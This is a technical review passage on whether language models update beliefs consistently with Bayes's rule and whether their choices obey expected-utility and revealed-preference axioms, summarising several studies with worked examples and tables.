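A model can update its probabilities consistently with the likelihoods it gives, even if those likelihoods are inaccurate. Filbry and colleagues tested for this consistency with the game of 20 questions, using 40 target animals. After each answer, they asked the model how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far, and compared this with the posterior implied by the model's own probabilities for each question. For example, suppose an otter and a cat are the only candidates and are equally likely. If the model gives the otter a 90% chance and the cat a 20% chance of a "yes" to "Does it swim?", then after a "yes" the otter's probability should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%.

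Without reasoning mode, the models' posteriors soon departed from the implied ones. Reasoning mode helped all three models that had it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The test is limited because the researchers set the prior themselves, treating all candidates as equally likely, and multiplied the probabilities for successive questions as if the answers were independent for any given animal. A model that treats "Does it swim?" and "Does it live in water?" as overlapping evidence would have good reason to depart from this product.

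Whether a model's update looks Bayesian can depend on how the model is asked. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence in several ways and measured how far their updates deviated from Bayesian ones, which they call the information processing gap. They calculated the Bayesian updates from the models' own priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses. With some methods, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian. With others, the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian updates would have.

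Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' likelihoods were wrong. If a model's likelihoods are poor, forcing it to update exactly can make its answers worse. Suppose the light comes on for 60% of sound batteries, but the mechanic believes it comes on for only 20%. The correct posterior is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42) = 0.36, but applying Bayes's rule exactly to the mechanic's own numbers gives 0.63. A mechanic who ignored the rule and said 0.45 would be inconsistent but closer to the correct answer.

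*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger models update more consistently with the theorem. It compares the changes in a model's probabilities with the changes that the model's own likelihoods require, and summarises the match as a coefficient. Across the models tested, which had only been trained to predict text, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Fluri and colleagues had found that adherence to Bayes's rule improved little between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results may differ because the 2025 coefficient is based on correlation, so a model that always changed its log-odds by half the required amount could still get a perfect score, while Fluri and colleagues counted large violations of the equation.

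The order of the questions can also affect a model's answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats on GPT-4o and a Claude model a 2019 experiment first run on people, which includes a scenario about whether a man or a woman is a doctor or a nurse. Like people, both models gave posteriors close to those implied by their own earlier answers. But the models' posteriors depended substantially on the order of the questions, more than people's did. One prior and one pair of likelihoods imply only one posterior, so at least some of these answers were inconsistent with one another.

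### Does learning from examples follow Bayes's rule?

A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Several researchers have proposed that this ability, called in-context learning, is a form of Bayesian inference. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) supports a version of this idea. Models often started with biased probabilities for a coin, but as the prompt included more flips, those probabilities changed broadly as Bayes's rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the initial bias.

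*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reached a more negative conclusion by testing a version of the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and then generates flips 51 to 74 itself. Its probability of heads on flip 75 should, on average, equal its probability of heads on flip 51, because the invented flips contain no information about the coin. The researchers had each model continue a series many times and compared the results with those of a Bayesian program.

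They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. The models failed more often when they generated 100. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when each example recorded whether a patient had a symptom and whether they had a disease.

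Occasional lapses could explain part of the trouble with long series. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem, so they focused on short series and designed their tests to be robust to outliers.

A model can also fail this test without breaking the axioms of probability. A model that generates one token at a time defines a single distribution over whole series, since the probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Its successive probabilities for any one flip, such as flip 75, must therefore satisfy the martingale property. Falck and colleagues compare the probabilities of different flips, which need to match only if the order of the flips carries no information, a condition called exchangeability. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was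 wearing down would also fail the test. Failure is a mistake when the order is known to be irrelevant, as it is for the patients in Falck and colleagues' drug trial example. A company that used a failing model to fill in the missing half of a trial could get a different answer depending on which patient it filled in first.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question many times in a row. Before each answer, they recorded the exact probability the model gave each option. The model's own answers are not new evidence about the question, so these probabilities should stay the same on average. In an example with Llama, the probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled.

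Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as a coherent belief that the model needs time to reach. They tried two ways to reach it sooner. One was to put five seed answers in the prompt, which the model had given when asked the question normally. The other was fine-tuning, or further training, which moved the model's probabilities for early answers towards its own probabilities a few answers later. These are the results for Llama on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions:

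| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single answer | 78.0% | 0.345 | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 0.643 | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers after five seed answers | 78.0% | 0.432 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, with five seed answers | 77.0% | 0.330 | 0.067 |

These Brier scores add up the errors for all the options, so they are higher than scores for yes-or-no questions. Without seed answers, the probabilities settled at much worse values than the model would normally have started with, so it is hard to regard them as the model's true belief. The prompt asked for a series of answers and showed a varied series of letters as an example of the format, which may itself have encouraged varied answers.

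Fine-tuning gave more encouraging results, reducing the drift in both models on all three sets of questions. With five seed answers, the fine-tuned Llama's predictions also had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the ordinary single answer on all three. The training target came entirely from the model's own predictions, so this improvement did not require the correct answers. Kim and colleagues caution that less drift does not guarantee better calibration. Seed answers alone, for example, raised the calibration error on CommonsenseQA.

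The martingale property can also show whether an agent reacts too much or too little, even when nobody knows the correct posterior. For a Bayesian, the expected squared change in a probability p equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p). A larger average squared change is a sign of overreaction, and a smaller one is a sign of underreaction. In the mechanic's case, the squared change averages 0.38 × 0.332² + 0.62 × 0.203² = 0.067, and the uncertainty falls on average from 0.210 to 0.143, which is also 0.067.

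*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this measure to AI agents that choose biochemical designs over several rounds. It also tests whether an agent's current probabilities predict how they will change next, which they should not. Most of the agents' prior knowledge disappears at the first update, which rules out the explanation that they cling to what they knew at the start. Later updates are better calibrated. The study measured the probabilities indirectly, using a second language model to infer them from the agents' written reasoning.

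### Are models Bayesian on average?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian, because shuffling the examples in a prompt changes the prediction. They argue that the important question is how much less accurate this makes the predictions. They measure the loss of accuracy in bits, using a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster more the less probability it gave to what happened.

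Suppose the Bayesian prediction for the next flip is 50%, and a model predicts 40% with the examples in one order and 60% in the other. Its average prediction is exactly right. Each single prediction costs 0.029 bits more than the Bayesian one:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) = 0.029

Chlon and colleagues prove that the average loss from using one order always equals the loss of the averaged prediction plus an extra loss from not averaging.

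In one test, Qwen2.5 models from 2024 received a series of 256 zeros and ones and predicted the next digit. After a small adjustment to keep any probability from reaching zero, their prediction loss exceeded a Bayesian predictor's by 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. So a model can violate exchangeability and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian predictor.

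This result is weaker than it may sound. The smaller model's probabilities differed from the Bayesian ones by about four percentage points on average, whereas after 256 digits, the share of ones so far would be within half a point of the Bayesian probability. Chlon and colleagues also show that when there are few examples, the models' predictions are closer to Bayesian prediction than to raw counting. But raw counting is a weak comparison there, because it gives zero probability to any digit that has not yet appeared.

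Under a logarithmic score, averaging differing predictions improves on their average score whatever process produced them, so the benefit of averaging is not evidence of Bayesian inference either. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that order effects make a model useless for prediction, but a person who asks only once still gets the error for the order they used. Shuffling the examples and averaging several answers can reduce that error, provided that the order really is irrelevant.

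### Can training teach a model to update?

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested updating through a model's recommendations instead of its stated probabilities. The model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. After each round, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on 100 new sets of flights.

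A program that starts with all 624 possible sets of preferences equally likely, and updates them by Bayes's rule, was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would score 33%. Over the same rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51%, GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, and Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight models, from 45% to 58%. People improved from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, and neither did extending the test to 30 rounds.

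Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always made the correct recommendation. In the other, the examples showed the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. They trained only on flights and then tested the models on hotels and on shopping for real products as well:

| Model | Training examples | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels, final round | Shopping, final round |
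|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Correct answers | 48% | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 57% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct answers | 43% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 55% | 68% | 59% | 69% |

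Models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses did better in every case than models trained on the correct answers. A likely reason is that the program bases its guesses only on what the conversation has revealed. The correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the traveller has not yet shown, so a model cannot learn from the conversation why that answer is correct.

The transfer to hotels and shopping shows that the models learned more than facts about flights. But all three tasks involve inferring a person's tastes from repeated choices, so they don't show that the training would improve updating on a medical test or a news report. The researchers also tested the models with 500 people playing the traveller. The untrained models did well from the start, because most people have predictable preferences, such as for lower prices, but they did not improve over the rounds. The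 fine-tuned models improved and did better than the Bayesian program, whose calculations assumed that people always choose according to their preferences.

Qiu and colleagues did not test models trained to reason, and the models they tested are now old. The ProteinWorld results suggest that newer models would do better if they wrote out the calculation, but the ProteinWorld prompt supplied every likelihood, while the booking assistant has to work out what a choice reveals. Evidence on reasoning in less structured tasks is mixed. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) describes departures from optimal inference in terms of factors such as memory and choice bias, and finds that reasoning brings models' inference closer to people's. That may not bring it closer to Bayes's rule, since people in the flight task were 34 points less accurate than the Bayesian program after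 five rounds.

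## Do models' choices obey the axioms of expected utility?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) apply to choices as the probability axioms apply to forecasts. Researchers test each axiom with a different kind of question, and some tests are much easier to pass than others.

Tak and colleagues tested all four axioms in January 2026 on small open models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Each prompt offered two options, and the model could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B. Each prompt described two investments by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. The model had to choose one with a single token, without reasoning.

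### Completeness

Forced choices can't test completeness, because a model that has no preference must still pick an option. Buchanan and Foster score completeness as the share of token probability that falls on the permitted labels, which only measures how well a model keeps to the answer format. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758, and most of the other models scored close to 1.

Tak and colleagues asked models to choose between two options, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and then asked again with the options in the opposite order. They counted a violation if the answer changed with the order or if the model called the options incomparable. This catches a bias towards the first option, but a model can pass by applying a fixed rule that doesn't reflect a preference. In one example, when asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3 8B reasoned that an AI cannot receive money, concluded that it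 should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

A better test improves one option slightly. Suppose a model reports no preference between funding a theatre and funding a playground, and the researcher then adds $10 to the theatre's grant. If the model was indifferent before, it should now prefer the theatre, because the extra $10 improves an option it had ranked equal to the playground. If the model still reports no preference, it was not indifferent, and the most likely explanation is that it cannot rank the two projects.

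The small-improvement test needs to offer an answer such as "no preference", because forced choices give ambiguous results. A model might choose the theatre half the time both before and after the improvement, yet always choose the larger theatre grant over the smaller one. This could mean that the model can't compare the projects, or that its judgement of such different projects varies too much for $10 to matter. No published study appears to have run this test on a language model's own preferences.

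Models may not answer "can't decide" even when that option is available and correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two bundles a set of preferences described in the prompt would favour. When the description did not settle the question, two models almost never answered "can't decide". They answered every matching question correctly when the description did settle it, so the task itself was not too hard. These preferences came from the prompt and not from the models, but the result suggests that if a model does not report that two options are incomparable, this is weak evidence that it can compare them.

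### Transitivity

To test transitivity, researchers ask about every pair in a set of three or more options and look for cycles. One of Tak and colleagues' sets consists of telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent, which also results in a death. Random choices would avoid a cycle in 75% of triples on average, so only a score well above that is good evidence of transitivity.

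Buchanan and Foster counted only triples in which the model's first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and measured how often the model also chose A over C. A random chooser would score 0.5. Eleven of the 12 models scored between 0.957 and 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857. Preferences between investments that differ in only two numbers therefore seem almost free of cycles.

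The results are less tidy for moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), the models read pairs of short stories and judged which contained the worse wrong. Each story violated one of seven moral principles: avoiding physical harm, avoiding emotional harm, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers used six groups of stories of decreasing severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models. They took the probabilities from the first token of each answer, with reasoning mode off, and compared each set with three standards:

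| Standard | Sets that met it, out of 60 | GPT-5.2's sets, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more probable answer for every pair | 36 | 10 |
| One ranking predicts every answer with a probability of at least 90% | 8 | 6 |
| A random mixture of rankings could produce all the probabilities | 13 | 5 |

The mixture standard allows a model to have several rankings and use a different one each time, but it still limits how often the model can give each answer. Suppose a model judges physical harm worse than unfairness 90% of the time, and unfairness worse than disloyalty 90% of the time. Under the mixture standard, the model uses a ranking that contradicts the first judgement 10% of the time, and one that contradicts the second 10% of the time. It therefore uses a ranking that agrees with both at least 80% of the time, and any such ranking also makes physical harm worse than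 disloyalty. If the model judges physical harm worse than disloyalty only 60% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain its answers, even though its more common answers to the three pairs all fit a single ranking.

The models' answers fit a ranking of the seven principles in 36 of 60 sets, far more than expected by chance. Random answers to all 21 pairs of principles would fit some ranking only about once in 416 attempts. But reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group of stories, Grok ranked physical harm as the most serious wrong in one order and the second least serious in the other.

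This instability was hidden when Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair. After averaging, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. All of them put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact, because for at least three of the models the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets that went into it. That may be too strong, since averaging over both orders is a reasonable way to remove a bias towards one position, and four models would be unlikely to agree so closely if their averages contained only noise. The averages probably reflect a real tendency that is too weak to determine the answer to a particular question.

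Buchanan and Foster found so few cycles partly because they averaged the two orders before testing for transitivity, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. The investments Buchanan and Foster used were also much easier to compare than moral stories.

Prices can also reveal a cycle. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price they would accept for an object they owned, such as a mug, and the highest price they would pay for it if they did not own it. People usually ask more to sell than they would pay to buy. On average, the models did the opposite. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy one for $10, a trader can buy its mug and sell it back, leaving the model with the same mug and $2 less. This is a money pump. Tak and colleagues report the result separately from their scores for the axioms, and suggest that training models to be helpful may make them ask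 for too little.

### Continuity

To test continuity, Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. They raised p from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passes if it switches from the sure amount to the gamble and never switches back.

The prompt also includes an instruction to maximise monetary gain. The correct switching point is therefore 50%, where the gamble is worth $20 on average, so the test partly measures whether the model can calculate an average. The test is also stricter than the continuity axiom, which a model could satisfy even if it switched back and forth.

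Buchanan and Foster's test is much easier to pass. They chose one investment that the model preferred to a reference investment and one that it ranked below the reference, then compared several investments in between with the reference. A model passed if it preferred some of these to the reference and the reference to others. All 12 models scored 1.000. Since the two original investments fall on either side of the reference, a model's preference will almost inevitably switch somewhere between them, and it could switch several times and still pass. The investments in between also had intermediate returns and risks and were not lotteries between the original two, so the result provides little evidence about whether models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom.

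The models also had perfect scores for monotonicity, which here means preferring an investment with both a higher expected return and a lower risk. This shows that they read the numbers correctly and treated risk as undesirable. Expected utility theory doesn't require this preference, because an agent that enjoys risk can also satisfy the axioms.

### Independence and the Allais choices

The Allais choices become easier to compare if each gamble is a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

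| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 | Average prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| First choice, riskier option | $2,500 | $0 | $2,400 | $2,409 |
| Second choice, safer option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 | $816 |
| Second choice, riskier option | $2,500 | $0 | $0 | $825 |

The two choices differ only on tickets 35 to 100. Within each choice, the safer and riskier options pay the same on those tickets, so the independence axiom requires the same decision both times.

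The utilities give the same result. Set u($0) = 0. A person who takes the safer option in the first choice must have

u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.66·u($2,400), or 0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500).

Taking the riskier option in the second choice requires 0.33·u($2,500) > 0.34·u($2,400), the opposite of what the first choice requires. No utility function satisfies both inequalities, however much the person dislikes risk.

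This pattern could come from a failure of completeness rather than independence. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained it this way. On Levi's account, a person may be unable to rank the safer and riskier options, and then either one is permissible in each choice. Without a test for missing preferences, the Allais choices can't show which axiom failed.

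Tak and colleagues' test of independence is easier than the Allais choices. In their example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, and both options pay $10 otherwise. The first option is never worse and often better, so the model faces no trade-off between safety and a larger prize. The prompt again includes an instruction to maximise gain. An agent that maximises the average prize would also pass the Allais test, because the riskier option's average prize is $9 higher in both choices.

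Tak and colleagues found that reasoning mode improved results in every family of models they compared, and they conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. Part of the improvement may come from better arithmetic, since calculating an average helps on two of the four tests. But even when the prompt gave it no goal, Qwen3 4B in reasoning mode switched sharply from a sure amount to a gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. Without reasoning, the models' choices often depended only weakly on the averages. Reasoning therefore seems to lead these models both to adopt a particular utility function, in which every extra dollar is worth the same, and to apply it more consistently.

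### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has a similar name to the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, but it concerns the menu of options rather than lotteries. It requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the other two. An agent could satisfy either condition and violate the other. For example, it could make the Allais choices, which violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, and still satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives.

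Buchanan and Foster added a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. They then measured the factor k by which the odds between the original two changed:

Index = 2 / (1 + k)

The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as they change more. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2.

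Such changes often don't change the decision. If a model favours one investment by 99 to 1, it still favours it by more than 6 to 1 after those odds are divided by 15. The added investment therefore changes the decision mainly when the model is close to indifferent.

The index also gives high scores to models whose choices depend little on the options. A model that chose at random would score a perfect 1, because its odds would never change. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest and responded least to return and risk, while Gemma 4 scored lowest and responded most. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is an exception, because it responded strongly and still scored 0.802. Even so, the scores are a poor guide to which model has more stable preferences.

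The bias towards one position was so strong that most models gave nearly all the probability to one label when both options were the same investment. This bias could decide the choice between two different investments that are almost equally attractive.

### Can any utility function explain a set of purchases?

Tests of single axioms can miss contradictions that involve many choices. Economists have an exact test for data in which an agent repeatedly spends a budget at different prices. Each purchase reveals that the chosen bundle is at least as good as any other bundle the agent could have afforded. Assuming that more is always better, the chosen bundle must be strictly better than any bundle that would have left money over. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of these comparisons that contains a strict one.

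The economist S. N. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some increasing utility function explains all of them. Two purchases are enough for a violation:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

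On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's bundle and kept $2. Monday's choice therefore implies that Monday's bundle is better, and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite, so no utility function can fit both choices.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. It is the largest factor by which every budget can be multiplied so that the contradictions disappear. In the example, neither bundle is affordable on the other day once the $10 budgets fall below $8, so the index is 0.8. Choices that satisfy GARP have an index of 1.

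The index can understate a problem, because removing one comparison is enough to break a cycle. If Monday's bundle had cost $9.50 on Tuesday, the index would be 0.95, even though the shopper's choice on Monday would be just as hard to explain. If it had cost exactly $10, the index would be 1 despite the violation. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties. He also discusses indices based on the money an opponent could extract, which are positive whenever GARP fails. In the example, a trader could buy each bundle for $8 on the day it is cheap and sell it to the shopper for $10 on the other day, gaining $4 in total.

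Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran this test on GPT-3.5 with budgets for risky investments, payments over time, gifts to another person, and food. The average index exceeded 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people. The results depended on how the questions were framed, but not on the randomness setting or on demographic details in the prompt. For comparison, simulated subjects who chose at random averaged only 0.60 in a human study, *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*.

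Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated two of these tasks on four later models. In the risk task, a model divides 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, and one account, picked at random, pays out. In the social task, it divides the points between itself and another person. Each model made 25 decisions, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. In the standard version, the model answered one question at a time and could see its earlier answers. These are the average indices:

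| Model and task | Standard version | All 25 questions in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
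| Qwen2.5 7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

Averages for people in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for the social task. Putting all the questions in one prompt made the small models much less consistent. Wang and colleagues suggest that this left the models less room to reason step by step. By contrast, a single prompt made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities for stock returns almost perfectly coherent. The results may differ because a model can make related probabilities fit by simple addition, while no equally simple sum links one budget to the next.

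A model can get a high index by following a simple rule. A model that always answers "50 points each" scores 1, the maximum, because its answers fit a utility function equal to the product of the two payoffs. A model that always puts every point in the account with the better exchange rate also scores 1. The index therefore can't distinguish a model that weighs the options from one that follows a rule of thumb. Similarly, a forecaster who always answers 50% passes many consistency checks.

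Tasks with two goods also can't reveal longer cycles, because any violation in them must involve a direct conflict between two purchases. Andrews suggests testing models in richer settings, since it is easy to collect many answers from a model. But adding goods alone would make the test weaker. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100% as the number of goods grows. In their example with two budgets, about 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% pass with three. A demanding test with many goods therefore needs many more budgets.

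The evidence on how assigned roles affect models' choices is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model a gender, an age or an occupation had no clear effect on its index. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that models can appear rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others.

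### Can one set of beliefs and one utility function explain the choices?

GARP allows any increasing utility function over bundles, so choices can satisfy it without maximising expected utility. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito introduced a stricter condition for choices whose outcomes depend on uncertain events. They proved that choices meet it if and only if one probability distribution and one concave utility function for money explain them all. Concave means that an extra dollar is never worth more to an agent that has more money.

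Suppose an agent can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. It makes two purchases, with the same information about the weather each time:

| Round | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | $0.30 | 50 rain, 20 dry | $36 |
| 2 | $0.40 | $0.40 | 30 rain, 30 dry | $24 |

These purchases satisfy GARP because they reveal only a preference for the first bundle over the second. The agent chose the first bundle in round 1, when it could have afforded the second. In round 2, the first bundle would have cost $28, and the agent had only $24.

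These choices still don't fit expected utility. In round 2, rain and dry tickets cost the same and the agent buys equal numbers of each, which suggests that it considers rain and dry weather equally likely. In round 1, a rain ticket costs twice as much as a dry one, so an agent with those beliefs should buy fewer rain tickets than dry ones, but it buys more than twice as many. A stronger belief in rain could explain round 1, but then the agent should also buy more rain tickets than dry ones in round 2, when rain tickets are cheaper relative to dry ones.

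The Echenique–Saito condition detects such conflicts by comparing payoffs and prices. Between rounds 1 and 2, the agent moved from rain tickets towards dry tickets even though rain tickets had become relatively cheaper. In larger sets of choices, the condition also covers longer chains of comparisons, and a linear program can check all of them. Andrews proposes an index, similar to the one for GARP, that discounts the larger payoff in each comparison until the conflict disappears. The index equals 1 exactly when the condition holds and is about 0.67 for these two rounds.

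In August 2026, Andrews knew of no test of this kind on a language model, and none seems to have appeared since. In related work on people, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) applies exact tests of expected utility to investment choices and extends the efficiency index to measure how far those choices depart from expected utility.

Helzner assumes that a model maximises expected utility with some random error, and estimates how closely its choices follow expected utility. He tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at different temperature settings on two tasks, sorting insurance claims and betting on urns. The estimate changed with temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task. Because the method assumes expected utility, it can't show whether a different theory would explain the choices better. It also revealed little about the models' beliefs and utilities separately, since different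 combinations of the two fitted the choices about equally well.

One result suggests that models might fail the Echenique–Saito test. Tak and colleagues offered a prize for drawing a red ball from either of two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with unknown proportions. Most of the models nearly always chose the known urn. This could be coherent, because a model might believe that the unknown urn contains mostly black balls. But if it also preferred the known urn when betting on black, it would have to give both red and black a probability below 50% in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two must add up to 100%. The prompts that Tak and colleagues describe offer a prize only for red, so their result does not show whether the models would fail the test.

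## Do models have utility functions that emerge with scale?

Most tests of the expected utility axioms use narrow sets of options, such as small gambles or budgets for two goods. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked whether a single utility function could explain a model's choices among hundreds of unrelated states of the world. They conclude that one can for large models, and that it explains the choices better as models become more capable. They call this the emergence of value systems. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, they wrote of "genuine internal utilities". They dropped the word "genuine" from the version published later that year at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

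### From forced choices to fitted utilities

The researchers used 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence. Some are personal, such as "You receive a kayak", and others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. According to the text, they tested 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, although an appendix lists 33. All date from 2024 or earlier, and they include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters.

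Each model answered each question 20 times, ten times in each order. Because the answers often varied, the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so the probability of choosing x over y is:

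P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4:

P(horse over kayak) = Φ( (0.9 − 0.5) / √(0.09 + 0.16) ) = Φ(0.8) = 0.79

The chooser should therefore pick the horse in about 16 of 20 answers. The fitting program works backward from the observed choices, searching for the means and standard deviations that come closest to reproducing them. An outcome's fitted utility is its mean.

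The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only 8,965 of them. They used the answers to fit a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in total. They first compared each outcome with two others chosen at random. They then added pairs in batches of 500 and refitted the utilities after each batch, favouring pairs with similar fitted utilities and pairs whose outcomes had been compared few times. Pairs with similar utilities are the most informative. If a model prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact in all 20 answers, the gap between their utilities must be large, but we can't tell from the answers how large.

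Some answers depended only on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, though it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" indicates indifference when the prompt forces a choice, and that averaging the two orders correctly turns this into a 50% preference. They note that averaging made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models. But averaging would remove a position bias whatever its cause, so the improvement is weak evidence that the cause is indifference.

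The car example also doesn't show that GPT-4o was indifferent. Slightly improving one option, such as by raising the $3,000 to $3,100, would help show whether it was indifferent or couldn't rank the two.

### How well does one ranking predict the choices?

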